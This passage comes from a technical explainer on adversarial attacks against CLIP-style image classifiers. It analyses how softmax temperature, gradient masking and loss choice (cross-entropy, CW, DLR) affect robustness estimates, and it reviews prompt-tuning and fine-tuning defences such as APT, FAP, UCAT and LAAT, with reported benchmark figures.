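Suppose class a is more similar to the image than class b, so that u · w_a > u · w_b. Dividing both sides by a positive T preserves the inequality, and so does taking exponentials. The two probabilities share a denominator, so p_a > p_b for every T > 0. The ranking of the classes therefore does not depend on T.

The proof makes no assumption about the image, so it also covers attacked images. If an image z within the budget receives a wrong label at T = 0.01, it receives the same wrong label at T = 1 and T = 100. Changing T after training therefore neither adds nor removes adversarial images. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) describes this adjustment, usually called temperature scaling, as a way to change a model's confidence without altering its predictions.

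Measured robust accuracy would thus be the same at every T if the attack always found an adversarial image when one existed. PGD is not guaranteed to find one, and whether it does can depend on T.

Much of this carries over to SigLIP, which gives class k the probability

σ(t u · w_k + b), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here t is a learned scale with the same role as 1/T, and b is a learned bias. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), which introduced the method, starts with t = 10 and b = −10, so a pair with zero similarity begins with a match probability of 0.000045. Because nearly all pairs in a batch are mismatched, this low starting probability avoids large corrections early in training. Starting b at 0 instead lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 63.0% to 61.7%.

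Since σ is an increasing function and t and b are the same for every class, the class with the highest cosine is still the predicted class. The code in *CLIP overview*, a documentation page for the OpenCLIP software, likewise multiplies all the cosines by one scale and, if the model has a bias, adds it to every score. A system might instead accept every class whose sigmoid probability exceeds 0.5, for example when pictures contain several objects. It then accepts class k when u · w_k > −b/t, so changing t or b moves the boundary.

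### Where the gradient points

PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability:

L = −log p_y = −(u · w_y)/T + log Σ_k exp(u · w_k / T)

The first term has the gradient −w_y/T with respect to u. Differentiating the second gives Σ_k p_k w_k / T, so the two together are

∇ᵤL = (1/T) (Σ_k p_k w_k − w_y)

Because the probabilities sum to 1, this splits into a size and a direction:

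∇ᵤL = [(1 − p_y)/T] · (Σ_{k≠y} q_k w_k − w_y), where q_k = p_k / (1 − p_y)

The weight q_k is the probability of class k among the wrong classes alone. The attack pushes the image vector away from the true class and towards the average of the wrong classes, weighted by q_k. Multiplying by the transposed Jacobian of the encoder converts this direction into pixel changes.

T determines the weights. Suppose three wrong classes have similarities of 0.25, 0.24 and 0.15 to the image:

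| T | Weight of the class at 0.25 | Class at 0.24 | Class at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 44.0% | 39.8% | 16.2% |
| 1 | 34.5% | 34.2% | 31.3% |

As T approaches zero, all the weight goes to the most similar wrong class. As T grows, the weights become equal and the attack moves toward the average of all the classes. The difference between low and high T is larger with more classes. If one wrong class has a similarity of 0.25 and 998 others have 0.15, the most similar class receives 96% of the weight at T = 0.01 and 0.1% at T = 1.

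An image becomes adversarial as soon as one wrong class scores higher than the true one, so moving it toward the average of 999 wrong classes is usually a poor use of a limited number of steps. CLIP's own temperature gives the attack a much better direction, mainly toward the most similar wrong class, although that class does not always have the nearest decision boundary.

### When the gradient vanishes

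With only two classes, the direction is w_j − w_y at every temperature, and T affects only the factor (1 − p_y)/T:

| T | Similarity gap | Probability of the true class | (1 − p_y)/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.993 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 1 − 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.512 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.537 | 0.46 |

At T = 0.01, tripling the gap makes the gradient about 22,000 times smaller. At T = 1 it makes hardly any difference.

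With exact arithmetic, shrinking the gradient would not affect PGD, which uses only the sign of each entry. But computers round very small numbers to zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so PGD stops changing those pixels. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, note that single precision, the usual number format, can represent powers of two only down to about 2⁻¹²⁷. The probability of the wrong class falls below that when the gap divided by T exceeds about 88. This is gradient masking, in which an attack fails because its gradients are useless, even though adversarial images exist.

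For CLIP at T = 0.01, the gap would have to be about 0.88. The paintings described earlier had gaps of 0.07 to 0.17, so the original CLIP should rarely have this problem in single precision, and PGD does reduce its accuracy to zero. Rounding has a milder effect once the gap divided by T exceeds about 17. The computed p_y is then exactly 1, so the term that pushes the image away from w_y disappears and only the pull towards the wrong class remains. In half precision, the wrong class's probability also becomes zero at about this point, so an attack run entirely in half precision could stall on an image with a gap of only 0.17.

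Ordinary classifiers do not normalise their vectors, so their scores can be far larger. Croce and Hein showed the effect of this on a network that Atzmon and colleagues (2019) had trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They divided its scores, or logits, by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, equivalent to multiplying T by those numbers, and ran 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) on 1,000 test images. With the original scores, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. After rescaling, the same attack gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

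In Croce and Hein's larger comparison, the network's clean accuracy was 81.30%. They attacked the cross-entropy loss with six versions of PGD, which varied in step size and use of momentum, and accuracy was 78.94% under all six. Such different attacks would hardly agree to two decimals if they were working. When the same six versions used a loss that compares the scores directly, accuracy fell to between 40.2% and 42.3%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so the original claim was roughly right, and the overestimate from cross-entropy PGD would have misled only someone who relied on that attack.

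### A loss that ignores the scale

The loss that worked in that comparison comes from Carlini and Wagner:

CW = −z_y + max_{k≠y} z_k

where z_k is the score of class k, which for CLIP is u · w_k / T. It contains no exponentials, so its gradient does not shrink as the model becomes more confident. It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Its value still scales with the scores, however, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too.

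They therefore proposed the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max_{k≠y} z_k) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃)

Here π₁, π₂ and π₃ are the classes with the highest, second-highest and third-highest scores. Suppose the true class has a similarity of 0.28 and the next two have 0.25 and 0.24. The loss is −0.03/0.04 = −0.75. At T = 0.01 the scores are 28, 25 and 24, and the loss is still −3/4 = −0.75.

DLR and its gradient with respect to the pixels do not depend on the temperature or, for SigLIP, on the bias. Changing either one replaces every score z_k with a z_k + b, where a > 0, which leaves the order of the classes unchanged. The constant b then cancels in each difference, and the factor a cancels between numerator and denominator.

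For a correctly classified image the loss lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive only when the label is wrong. The denominator favours images in which the second class has come close to the first while the third lags behind, which steers the attack towards changing the label. It also means that DLR needs at least three classes, so it is undefined for a two-class task such as detecting tumours in PCAM. A targeted version aims at one chosen wrong class t:

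Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2)

AutoAttack, the standard test discussed in a later section, runs this version against nine wrong classes in turn.

Across 43 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and ImageNet models, the best fixed-step PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with CW and 50.47% with DLR. Relying on cross-entropy therefore overstated robustness by about four points on average, and by far more on some models. CW and DLR were about equal on average, but CW left up to 21 points more accuracy than DLR on individual models and was never more than 5 points better. On the Atzmon network, however, PGD with the untargeted DLR loss was weaker than with CW, though far stronger than with cross-entropy. It left 44% to 57% accuracy, depending on the settings.

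### Does training at a high temperature help?

Training is a different matter, because T then affects the weights and can move the boundaries. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, trained ordinary classifiers at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and reported large gains in robustness. They attacked every model at T = 1 with a budget of 8/255. These are their results, in percent, for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

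| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Accuracy under C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26 | 0 | 19.19 |
| 10 | 95.41 | 0.56 | 39.79 |
| 30 | 95.26 | 91.09 | 43.35 |
| 50 | 94.92 | 93.04 | 36.13 |
| 100 | 95.05 | 94.29 | 37.32 |

Losing only two points of accuracy to an attack at 8/255 would be extraordinary. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested at this perturbation size had 59.5% accuracy under attack, and needed adversarial training and additional data to reach that.

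Xuan and colleagues explain the result by the direction of the gradient. Training at a low temperature focuses on the wrong class that the model most often confuses with the right one, while training at a high temperature spreads the updates over all classes. They found that the distances from CIFAR-10 test images to the vectors representing the wrong classes became more equal as the training temperature rose, up to a point. There is then no obvious class for an untargeted attack to push the image toward. They also set T = 1 in the attacks so that a high temperature would not weaken the gradients.

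That choice probably had the opposite effect. A network with unnormalised scores can offset a high training temperature by producing larger scores. To be 99.3% confident at T = 50, it needs a gap of 250 between the top two scores. At T = 1, the wrong class then has a probability of e⁻²⁵⁰, which single precision rounds to zero. By the same calculation, the gap would be 50 after training at T = 10 and 150 after training at T = 30. The limit of 88 lies between these gaps, and accuracy under PGD jumps from 0.56% to 91.09% between the two temperatures. The calculation is rough because the true gaps differ from image to image, but masking would explain the jump well. It would also explain why Xuan and colleagues saw almost no change in the high-temperature models' scores after the attack.

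The C&W column is weak evidence of a real gain in robustness. At a training temperature of 1, C&W left 19.19% of images correctly classified while PGD left none, so this version of C&W misses many adversarial images that PGD finds. Xuan and colleagues also concede that their models are not robust to targeted attacks, and they class the DLR loss as targeted because it picks out the strongest wrong class. This concession largely rules out a real gain, because a wrong label within the perturbation budget counts whichever attack produced it. They report no results for AutoAttack or the DLR loss.

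Their experiment with adversarial training is harder to judge. They added a temperature to the loss on clean images and left the loss on attacked images at T = 1. As the temperature rose from 1 to 70, accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 42.63% to 49.16%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.67% to 84.28%. The gain could be real, but cross-entropy PGD alone cannot confirm it.

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) attacked language models that label film reviews as positive or negative. The attacks replace words or change letters, and each edit is chosen by its effect on the model's probabilities. When the researchers lowered a trained classifier's temperature until it was almost 100% confident in every prediction, its measured accuracy under attack more than tripled in some tests. Its true robustness could not have changed, because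 its decisions stayed the same.

To expose the effect, they fitted a new temperature on clean labelled examples so that the model's confidence fell to a reasonable level. They ran the attack on this rescaled model and then gave the resulting texts to the original, unscaled model. The table gives accuracy in percent under TextFooler, which swaps words, and DeepWordBug, which alters characters:

| Classifier and test | Clean | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
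|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.96 | 17.82 | 20.11 |
| Same model made overconfident | 88.96 | 54.35 | 65.60 |
| Overconfident model, attack recalibrated | 88.96 | 17.82 | 21.64 |
| Retrained at T = 1, attack recalibrated | 88.56 | 18.79 | 21.11 |
| Retrained at T = 200, attack recalibrated | 87.55 | 26.83 | 35.18 |

The apparent gain from overconfidence disappeared almost entirely. The models in the last two rows were trained the same way except for the temperature, and a gain of 8 to 14 points remained after recalibration. Training at a high temperature therefore made these text classifiers somewhat more robust. Without recalibration, part of any measured gain could have been masking.

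Recalibrating on clean data was not always enough. When Raina and colleagues made the model extremely underconfident instead, its accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack was 32.18%, and ordinary recalibration lowered it only to 31.52%. Searching directly for the temperature at which the attack worked best lowered it to 21.98%. Attacking another model and reusing the altered texts on this one was also less effective than adjusting the temperature.

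The same test works for images. The evaluator runs the attack at several temperatures, or with a loss such as DLR, and scores every resulting image on the unmodified classifier. An original image counts as a failure if any run produces a version within the budget that fools the classifier. A gain that survives this test is not an effect of the softmax scale. The PGD results of Xuan and colleagues have not passed it.

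Neither study trained CLIP. CLIP normalises its embeddings, which would prevent one source of the illusion because the encoder cannot offset a high training temperature by producing longer vectors. It could lower the loss only by changing the angles between images and texts, which might widen the margins. Whether that would produce enough robust accuracy to justify the loss in zero-shot performance remains an open question.

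### Which temperature an attack uses

A paper's formula does not always show the temperature its attack used. Xuan and colleagues write the attack gradient without a temperature, but they state in their description of the experiments that it was 1. For CLIP, a softmax written without T is more ambiguous, because the scores may already include the learned scale. They include it automatically if the attack takes them from the OpenCLIP function in *CLIP overview*. An attack that applies the softmax directly to the cosines uses T = 1, and so moves toward the average of all the classes.

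Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, include T in their formulas and discuss 0.01 as a typical learned value, but do not state which value their attacks used. Their version of AutoAttack combines a cross-entropy attack with a DLR attack, whose result does not depend on the temperature. Their plain PGD figures could depend on it, and stating the temperature next to the step size and the number of steps would remove that doubt.

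### Confidence under attack

Robust accuracy counts only labels, but some systems also use the classifier's confidence, for example to send uncertain pictures to a person. Such a safeguard helps against attacks only if attacked images make the model less certain. Lu and colleagues found that the opposite often happens with CLIP. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

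H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. With a ViT-B/32 on 16 datasets, 100-step attacks at 1/255 lowered both accuracy and entropy on most of the datasets. This held for PGD, CW and AutoAttack.

At a low temperature, an attack can make the model much more confident in its error than it was in the correct answer. Suppose there are two classes, and a clean image has a similarity of 0.28 to the right one and 0.25 to the wrong one. At T = 0.01, the model gives the right class a probability of 0.953, and the entropy is 0.19. If PGD keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, until the similarities are 0.22 to the right class and 0.32 to the wrong one, the wrong class has a probability of 0.99995, and the entropy is 0.0005.

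Raising T would make both predictions less confident, but with two classes it could not make the attacked image more uncertain than the other, because entropy depends only on the size of the gap between the two class scores divided by T. With more classes, raising T can change which image is more uncertain. Choosing a good temperature normally requires labelled validation images, as *Bridging the Confidence Gap* points out, and a zero-shot classifier has none.

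Lu and colleagues instead fine-tune the image encoder with a loss that accounts for uncertainty. Their method, UCAT (Uncertainty-Calibrated Adversarial fine-Tuning), treats CLIP's similarities as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities. The distribution has one positive parameter α_k per class, and these parameters sum to α₀. The average probability of class k is α_k/α₀, while α₀ measures the amount of evidence. Parameters of (6, 4) and (600, 400) both give average probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but the second pair represents far more certainty about them.

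The parameters come from the cosines:

α_k = exp((u · w_k + 1)/T′), with T′ = 0.07

Adding 1 makes the exponent non-negative, so every α_k is at least 1. The added 1 cancels when each α_k is divided by the sum of all the α_k, so the average probabilities are a softmax over the cosines at temperature T′. If T′ were equal to T, they would equal CLIP's own probabilities. At T′ = 0.07 they are softer, but the label is the same, by the proof above.

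Two kinds of uncertainty then have formulas. Aleatoric uncertainty, which reflects ambiguity between classes, is the expected entropy:

AU = −Σ_k (α_k/α₀) [ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Epistemic uncertainty reflects a lack of evidence, and for C classes it is

EU = C/(α₀ + C)

During fine-tuning, the text encoder stays fixed and the image encoder minimises

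L = −log p_y(x_adv) + λ KL( Dir(α_adv) ‖ Dir(α) )

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the attacked image x_adv. The second keeps the attacked image's Dirichlet distribution close to that of the clean image, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The number λ balances the two terms.

Comparing Dirichlet distributions detects a uniform shift in the similarities, which comparing softmax outputs misses. If an attack raised every similarity by 0.1, the softmax probabilities would stay the same, but every α_k would become 4.2 times larger, and the second term would penalise that change.

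Lu and colleagues tested what each part contributes by fine-tuning a ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet with 200 classes, using attacks at 1/255. The results are averages over 16 datasets, in percent:

| Training loss | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on attacked images | 43.83 | 29.86 | 28.74 |
| The same, plus KL between softmax outputs | 45.05 | 29.98 | 28.80 |
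| The same, plus KL between Dirichlet distributions (UCAT) | 54.17 | 32.20 | 30.58 |
| The same, with the Dirichlet KL reversed | 36.72 | 25.01 | 24.36 |

Clean accuracy rose by ten points, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose by less than two. Swapping the two distributions in the divergence made the model worse than using cross-entropy alone. Compared with the strongest competing method, which uses text-guided attention, UCAT's accuracy was more than four points higher on clean images but only 0.06 points higher under AutoAttack (30.58% against 30.52%).

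Such small differences in robust accuracy are weak evidence here, because the undefended ViT-B/32 averages 0.51% under AutoAttack in one of the paper's comparisons and 5.58% in another at the same budget. The version of AutoAttack that Lu and colleagues ran is intended for randomised defences and omits the targeted DLR attack, which Croce and Hein found stronger than the untargeted one in nearly all their tests on colour images.

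UCAT did worse than cross-entropy alone on two specialised datasets. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 2.26% on the satellite images of EuroSAT and 29.51% on PCAM, while cross-entropy reached 11.42% and 46.79%. Lu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's similarities on such images contain little reliable structure for the method to preserve. UCAT did better on photographs with several labelled objects, where the relations between classes should matter more. Under a CW attack at 2/255 on MS-COCO, its F1 score for the top three labels was 31.8, against 28.5 for the next best method.

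The method also improved calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model is right in 60% of the cases where it is 90% confident, its calibration error for those cases is 0.30. With training and AutoAttack both at 2/255, UCAT had the lowest average calibration error and the highest robust accuracy (20.67%) of the fine-tuned models. Entropy was again higher on attacked images than on clean ones, which a system needs if it filters out uncertain predictions.

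The evidence on epistemic uncertainty is weaker. At CLIP's usual temperature, α₀ is so large that EU is practically zero for every image, so Lu and colleagues applied a smoothing function and computed EU at a temperature of 0.07 and AU at 0.01. They argue that these adjustments change the size of the uncertainty values but not their order. That is true of each α_k separately but not always of their sum, α₀. Consider one image with similarities of 0.30 and 0.10 to two classes, and another with 0.26 to both. The first image has the larger α₀ at a temperature of 0.01, but the second does at 0.07. Changing the temperature can therefore change the ranking of images by epistemic uncertainty, although it never changes the ranking of classes for a given image.

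## How the text prompts affect robustness

Rewriting the prompts changes the class embeddings and takes far less computation than retraining the image encoder, but wording alone has little effect on robustness. Prompts learned from attacked images help more, though text-only prompts work only if the image encoder is already somewhat robust. An attacker who writes the text can also use it to attack the classifier.

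### Attacks that use the wrong prompt

Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) varied the attacker's and defender's prompts separately in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*. They used six prompts with a ViT-B/32: four written by hand, one of random letters ("nsek ljsd iofw enjk" before the class name) and one of random digits. For each pair, they ran a 100-step PGD attack with one prompt, classified the attacked images with the other, and averaged the results over 11 datasets.

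The defender's wording changed robust accuracy by about two points. Robust accuracy was 8.53% when the attacker and defender both used the random letters, and 10.55% when both used "this is a photo of a". These figures fit the adversarially fine-tuned encoder from the paper's main experiments, which had a robust accuracy of 10.3% at 4/255 with hand-written prompts. They probably don't come from the original CLIP, which has almost no accuracy left under attacks of any strength.

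A small effect is plausible because a new template probably moves all the class embeddings in much the same direction. A shift common to all classes cancels out of the margin, as with the modality gap, so only the part of the change that differs between classes can move a boundary.

The attacker's wording matters more. For five of the six defender prompts, the strongest attack used the same prompt as the defender, and in the sixth case it was within 0.06 points of the strongest. The first-order approximation from the section on embeddings explains this. With the defender's prompts, a pixel change δ alters the lead of class y over class j by g · δ, where g = Jᵀ(w_y − w_j). An attacker with other prompts has the embeddings w′ and computes

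g′ = Jᵀ(w′_y − w′_j)

The attack then moves every pixel value by ε against the sign of g′. This change reduces the true lead wherever g and g′ have the same sign and increases it elsewhere. If all entries of g had the same size and 80% of the signs agreed, the attack would have 80% − 20% = 60% of its full effect.

The loss to the attacker can be substantial when the defender's prompts are unusual. Li, Guan and colleagues tested this on prompts that they had learned by a method described below, again at 4/255:

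| Defender's learned prompts | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacker knows them | Attacker uses one of the six other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all classes | 54.95 | 24.76 | 35.26 to 37.92 |
| Separate for each class | 59.43 | 27.05 | 42.04 to 44.17 |

The attack is 10 to 17 points less effective when the attacker doesn't know the prompts, but it still flips roughly half to two-thirds as many images as it would with the right prompts.

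Keeping the prompts secret is a weak defence. Nie and colleagues showed that a label-free attack, which uses no prompts, works almost as well as the other attacks on undefended CLIP. An attacker can also use fuller descriptions of the classes. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* reports that richer class text produces adversarial images that still fool the classifier when the prompt wording changes slightly. In a fair robustness test, the attacker has the defender's exact prompts.

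### Learning prompts from attacked images

Li, Guan and colleagues went on to search for better prompts automatically. Their method, Adversarial Prompt Tuning (APT), replaces the words around the class name with M learned vectors:

t_k = [v₁] [v₂] … [v_M] [name of class k]

Each vector has the size of a word embedding, the list of 512 numbers by which CLIP's text encoder represents one word or word fragment. The vectors need not correspond to real words. Both encoders stay frozen, and training adjusts only the vectors:

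min over v of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, t(v), y) ]

Adversarial prompt tuning uses Mądry and colleagues' min-max objective but trains only the prompt vectors instead of the whole network. Sixteen vectors shared by all classes contain 8,192 parameters. Giving each ImageNet class its own sixteen vectors raises the total to 8.2 million.

During training, the inner attack needs to be recomputed as the prompts change. Li, Guan and colleagues tried generating the attacked images once, using the prompt "a photo of a", and reusing them throughout training, which takes much less computation. Robust accuracy at 4/255 was 12.30% with this method and 20.19% when they recomputed the attack with the current prompts at every step. The prompts had presumably adapted to images that were no longer adversarial for them. Changing the prompts as well as the image during the attack did not improve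 robustness further.

In the paper's main result, a single learned vector raised clean accuracy by 13 points and robust accuracy by 8.5 points at 4/255, averaged over 11 datasets. The paper's other four datasets are variants of ImageNet used only to test a change of image source. With 16 training images per class, one shared vector gained 10.7 and 6.4 points, so the 13- and 8.5-point gains probably come from training on all available images.

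Li, Guan and colleagues used a ViT-B/32 image encoder that they had already made robust with TeCoA, a method from Mao and colleagues that fine-tunes the encoder on attacked ImageNet images. When they tried APT on an encoder without such training, it failed to improve on hand-written prompts, or the training collapsed. This fits the geometry, since text prompts can move the boundaries between classes but cannot limit how far an attack moves the image vector. If the attack can move that vector past any nearby boundary, no choice of prompts will put the boundaries in a good place.

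With a robust encoder, the gains hold up under stronger attacks. Training on all images, with 16 vectors, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 8.55% to 19.69% with shared vectors and to 22.47% with separate ones. The next table compares APT with two other ways of adapting the same frozen encoder. One adds a learned border of pixels to every image, and the other discards the text encoder and trains an ordinary linear layer on the image vectors. Each cell gives clean and robust accuracy at 4/255, in percent, averaged over the 11 datasets:

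| Method | 1 image per class | 16 images per class | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts, no training | 33.0 / 10.3 | 33.0 / 10.3 | 33.0 / 10.3 |
| Learned border | 32.2 / 10.5 | 32.7 / 11.3 | 34.4 / 13.1 |
| Linear layer, no text | 19.2 / 8.5 | 51.5 / 22.9 | 54.9 / 27.5 |
| APT, shared vectors | 33.1 / 11.4 | 51.1 / 20.2 | 54.9 / 24.8 |
| APT, separate vectors | 28.1 / 8.1 | 54.2 / 20.7 | 59.4 / 27.0 |

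For ImageNet, "all images" means 100 per class. With plenty of data, a linear layer that uses no text is as robust as APT, so most of the improvement over hand-written prompts seems to come from labelled examples rather than from anything specific to text. Text is most useful when examples are scarce. With one image per class, shared prompts do slightly better than the untrained classifier, and the linear layer does worse.

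Training the prompts on attacked images makes the classifier more robust. On Flowers102, prompts trained with APT gave 11.2 points higher robust accuracy than prompts trained on clean images, and 2.3 points lower clean accuracy. On most of the datasets, the gain in robust accuracy was larger than the loss in clean accuracy.

Classifiers adapted in this way are no longer zero-shot. To test zero-shot robustness, Li, Guan and colleagues learned four shared vectors on ImageNet and applied them to the ten other datasets. Robust accuracy rose from 10.34% to 11.84%, a much smaller gain than those in the table, and clean accuracy fell from 32.32% to 32.01%.

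The learned vectors are hard to interpret. Li, Guan and colleagues looked up the nearest real word to each one. For DTD, a dataset of textures, the sixteen words included "soil", "washingtondc" and "popefrancis".

### Prompts in both encoders

Later methods also put learned vectors into the image encoder. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and represents each as a vector, so a method can insert extra vectors among them. These image prompts change how the encoder processes every image, even though its weights stay frozen. Unlike text prompts, they can therefore make the image vector itself more stable.

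Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, learn the image prompts and compute the text prompts from them with a linear map. Their method, FAP, uses a loss with a clean part and an adversarial part:

L = CE(clean similarities, y) + λ KL(clean similarities, attacked similarities)

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image, and the KL term keeps the attacked image's class probabilities close to those of the clean image. Zhou and colleagues argue that training a few prompts on attacked images alone is too difficult when CLIP is not yet accurate on the task. They trained on 16 images per ImageNet class, about 1% of the dataset.

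Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Cross-Modal Bidirectional Attribution*, compared several such methods on a ViT-B/32. They trained on 16 images per ImageNet class with attacks at 1/255, then tested on ImageNet and ten other datasets with 100-step PGD. The averages are in percent:

| Method | Learned prompts | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | none | 61.91 | 4.26 |
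| AdvVP | image | 43.69 | 13.56 |
| AdvVLP | image and text | 48.22 | 23.25 |
| FAP | image and text | 47.76 | 24.23 |
| Feng and colleagues' method | image and text | 49.67 | 24.69 |

Methods that prompt both the image and text encoders gain about 20 points of robust accuracy and lose 12 to 14 points of clean accuracy. They differ by less than two points. For comparison, the TeCoA encoder that Li, Guan and colleagues started from had 45.2% clean and 32.1% robust accuracy with hand-written prompts, on the same 11 datasets and at a perturbation size of 1/255. TeCoA, Mao and colleagues' method, updates the encoder's weights using all of ImageNet. The few-shot prompts reach about three-quarters of its robust accuracy with far less data, and differences in evaluation could account for part of the gap.

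Feng and colleagues penalize the model when an attack changes which image patches and words contribute most to its score. The benefit is clearest on the classes in each dataset that were left out of training, where robust accuracy was 25.44%, against 21.86% for FAP. On the training classes, the two methods were almost equal, at 38.22% and 38.05%. Much of the improvement on new classes came from adding a loss on clean images to a baseline trained only on attacked ones, which raised robust accuracy from 20.25% to 23.38%. The penalties added the remaining two points.

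*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 58.42% on ImageNet, compared with 22.33% for FAP, and a clean accuracy of 65.96%, compared with 59.69% for undefended CLIP. On Caltech101, the attack lowers the method's accuracy only from 91.12% to 86.94%. The results for undefended CLIP match those that Fu and Zhang obtained with PGD-10 at 1/255, so the attack was probably the same mild one. Such small drops are unusual for prompt tuning, and an adaptive attack would be needed to find out how much of the gain is real.

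*Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) also continues the work on text prompts alone, building on APT's combination of prompt tuning and adversarial training. Other methods tune a separate prompt for each test image, so they apply the defence during classification.

### Do the class embeddings lie too close together?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, suspected that the arrangement of the class embeddings was itself a problem. Their method, LAAT (Language-driven, Anchor-based Adversarial Training), trains an image network on attacked images, using class embeddings from CLIP's text encoder as fixed targets, or anchors. Because the text encoder gives related classes similar vectors, a network that has learned to recognise lions and tables under attack should also do reasonably well on tigers and chairs.

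Li, Zhang and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 to maximise the cosine between each attacked image and its anchor, CLIP's embedding of the image's class. After 200 passes over the data, the network's accuracy was still far below that of the same network trained with artificial anchors spread evenly over the sphere. CLIP's class embeddings had an average cosine of 0.70 to 0.78 with one another, depending on the model, compared with −0.01 for the evenly spread anchors. Even the embeddings of random sentences from Wikipedia had high cosines with one another. The researchers concluded that crowded anchors lie close to the decision boundaries and so leave more room for adversarial images.

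They therefore spread the anchors out before training. The algorithm finds the centre c of the class embeddings and measures the angle φ_k between each embedding and c. It then stretches all these angles in proportion until the largest, φ_max, becomes 90 degrees:

ŵ_k = cos(φ̂_k) c + sin(φ̂_k) n_k, where φ̂_k = 90° × φ_k/φ_max

Here n_k is the unit vector perpendicular to c that points towards class k. Stretching doesn't change n_k, so classes that lay in similar directions from the centre still do. For example, if the largest angle is 35 degrees, three classes at 28 degrees all move to 72 degrees. The similarity between two of them falls from 0.78 to 0.10 if their directions are unrelated (n₁ · n₂ = 0), and from 0.91 to 0.64 if their directions are related (n₁ · n₃ = 0.6). On CIFAR-100, the algorithm lowered the average similarity for the ViT-B/16 text encoder from 0.761 to 0.195.

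LAAT makes two more changes. It replaces the cosine objective with a cross-entropy at T = 1, and it adds a term that rewards similarity between the clean and attacked vectors of an image. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of each step with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-FS, a version of CIFAR-100 in which the test classes do not appear in training. Each test offers five classes, so guessing gives 20%. Robust accuracy is under 20-step PGD at 8/255:

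| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original anchors, cosine objective | 41.91 | 27.91 |
| Expanded anchors, cosine objective | 46.98 | 32.71 |
| Expanded anchors, cross-entropy | 54.02 | 37.69 |
| The same, plus clean-attacked similarity | 55.60 | 40.12 |

Expansion added about five points of robust accuracy, and so did the change of loss. The full method kept 36.45% under AutoAttack.

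### Crowding alone does not move the boundary

The explanation that Li, Zhang and colleagues give does not hold for a finished classifier. Suppose every class embedding consists of a common part μ and an individual part v_k scaled by a number s:

w_k = μ + s v_k

A small s means crowded embeddings. Suppose also that the embeddings all have the same length, so that normalising them does not affect the ranking. The score of class k is then

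u · w_k / T = u · μ / T + u · v_k / (T/s)

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. This leaves a classifier with embeddings v_k and temperature T/s. Shrinking s is therefore equivalent to raising the temperature, which doesn't change the predicted label of any image, clean or attacked.

The distance formula gives the same answer. If s halves and we ignore the change in overall length, the margin and the spacing between the two class embeddings both halve. The distance to the boundary is the margin divided by this spacing, so it stays the same.

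Crowding matters if the image vectors coincide with their anchors. The distance from an image vector equal to w_y to the boundary with class j is half the distance between w_y and w_j. That is 0.35 for two anchors with a similarity of 0.76 and 0.63 for two with a similarity of 0.20. CLIP's image vectors are far from their class embeddings because of the modality gap, but LAAT's cosine objective pushes image vectors towards their anchors. Cross-entropy only requires the right anchor to be closer than the others. When Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced the cosine objective with cross-entropy, the average similarity between images and their anchors fell from 0.455 to 0.205, while clean and robust accuracy both rose.

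Crowding can also affect training through the temperature. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained the full method, with expanded anchors, at several temperatures:

| Training temperature | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 44.37 | 32.51 |
| 0.07 | 51.43 | 35.23 |
| 0.2 | 58.80 | 37.52 |
| 0.5 | 56.07 | 40.17 |
| 1.0 | 55.60 | 40.12 |

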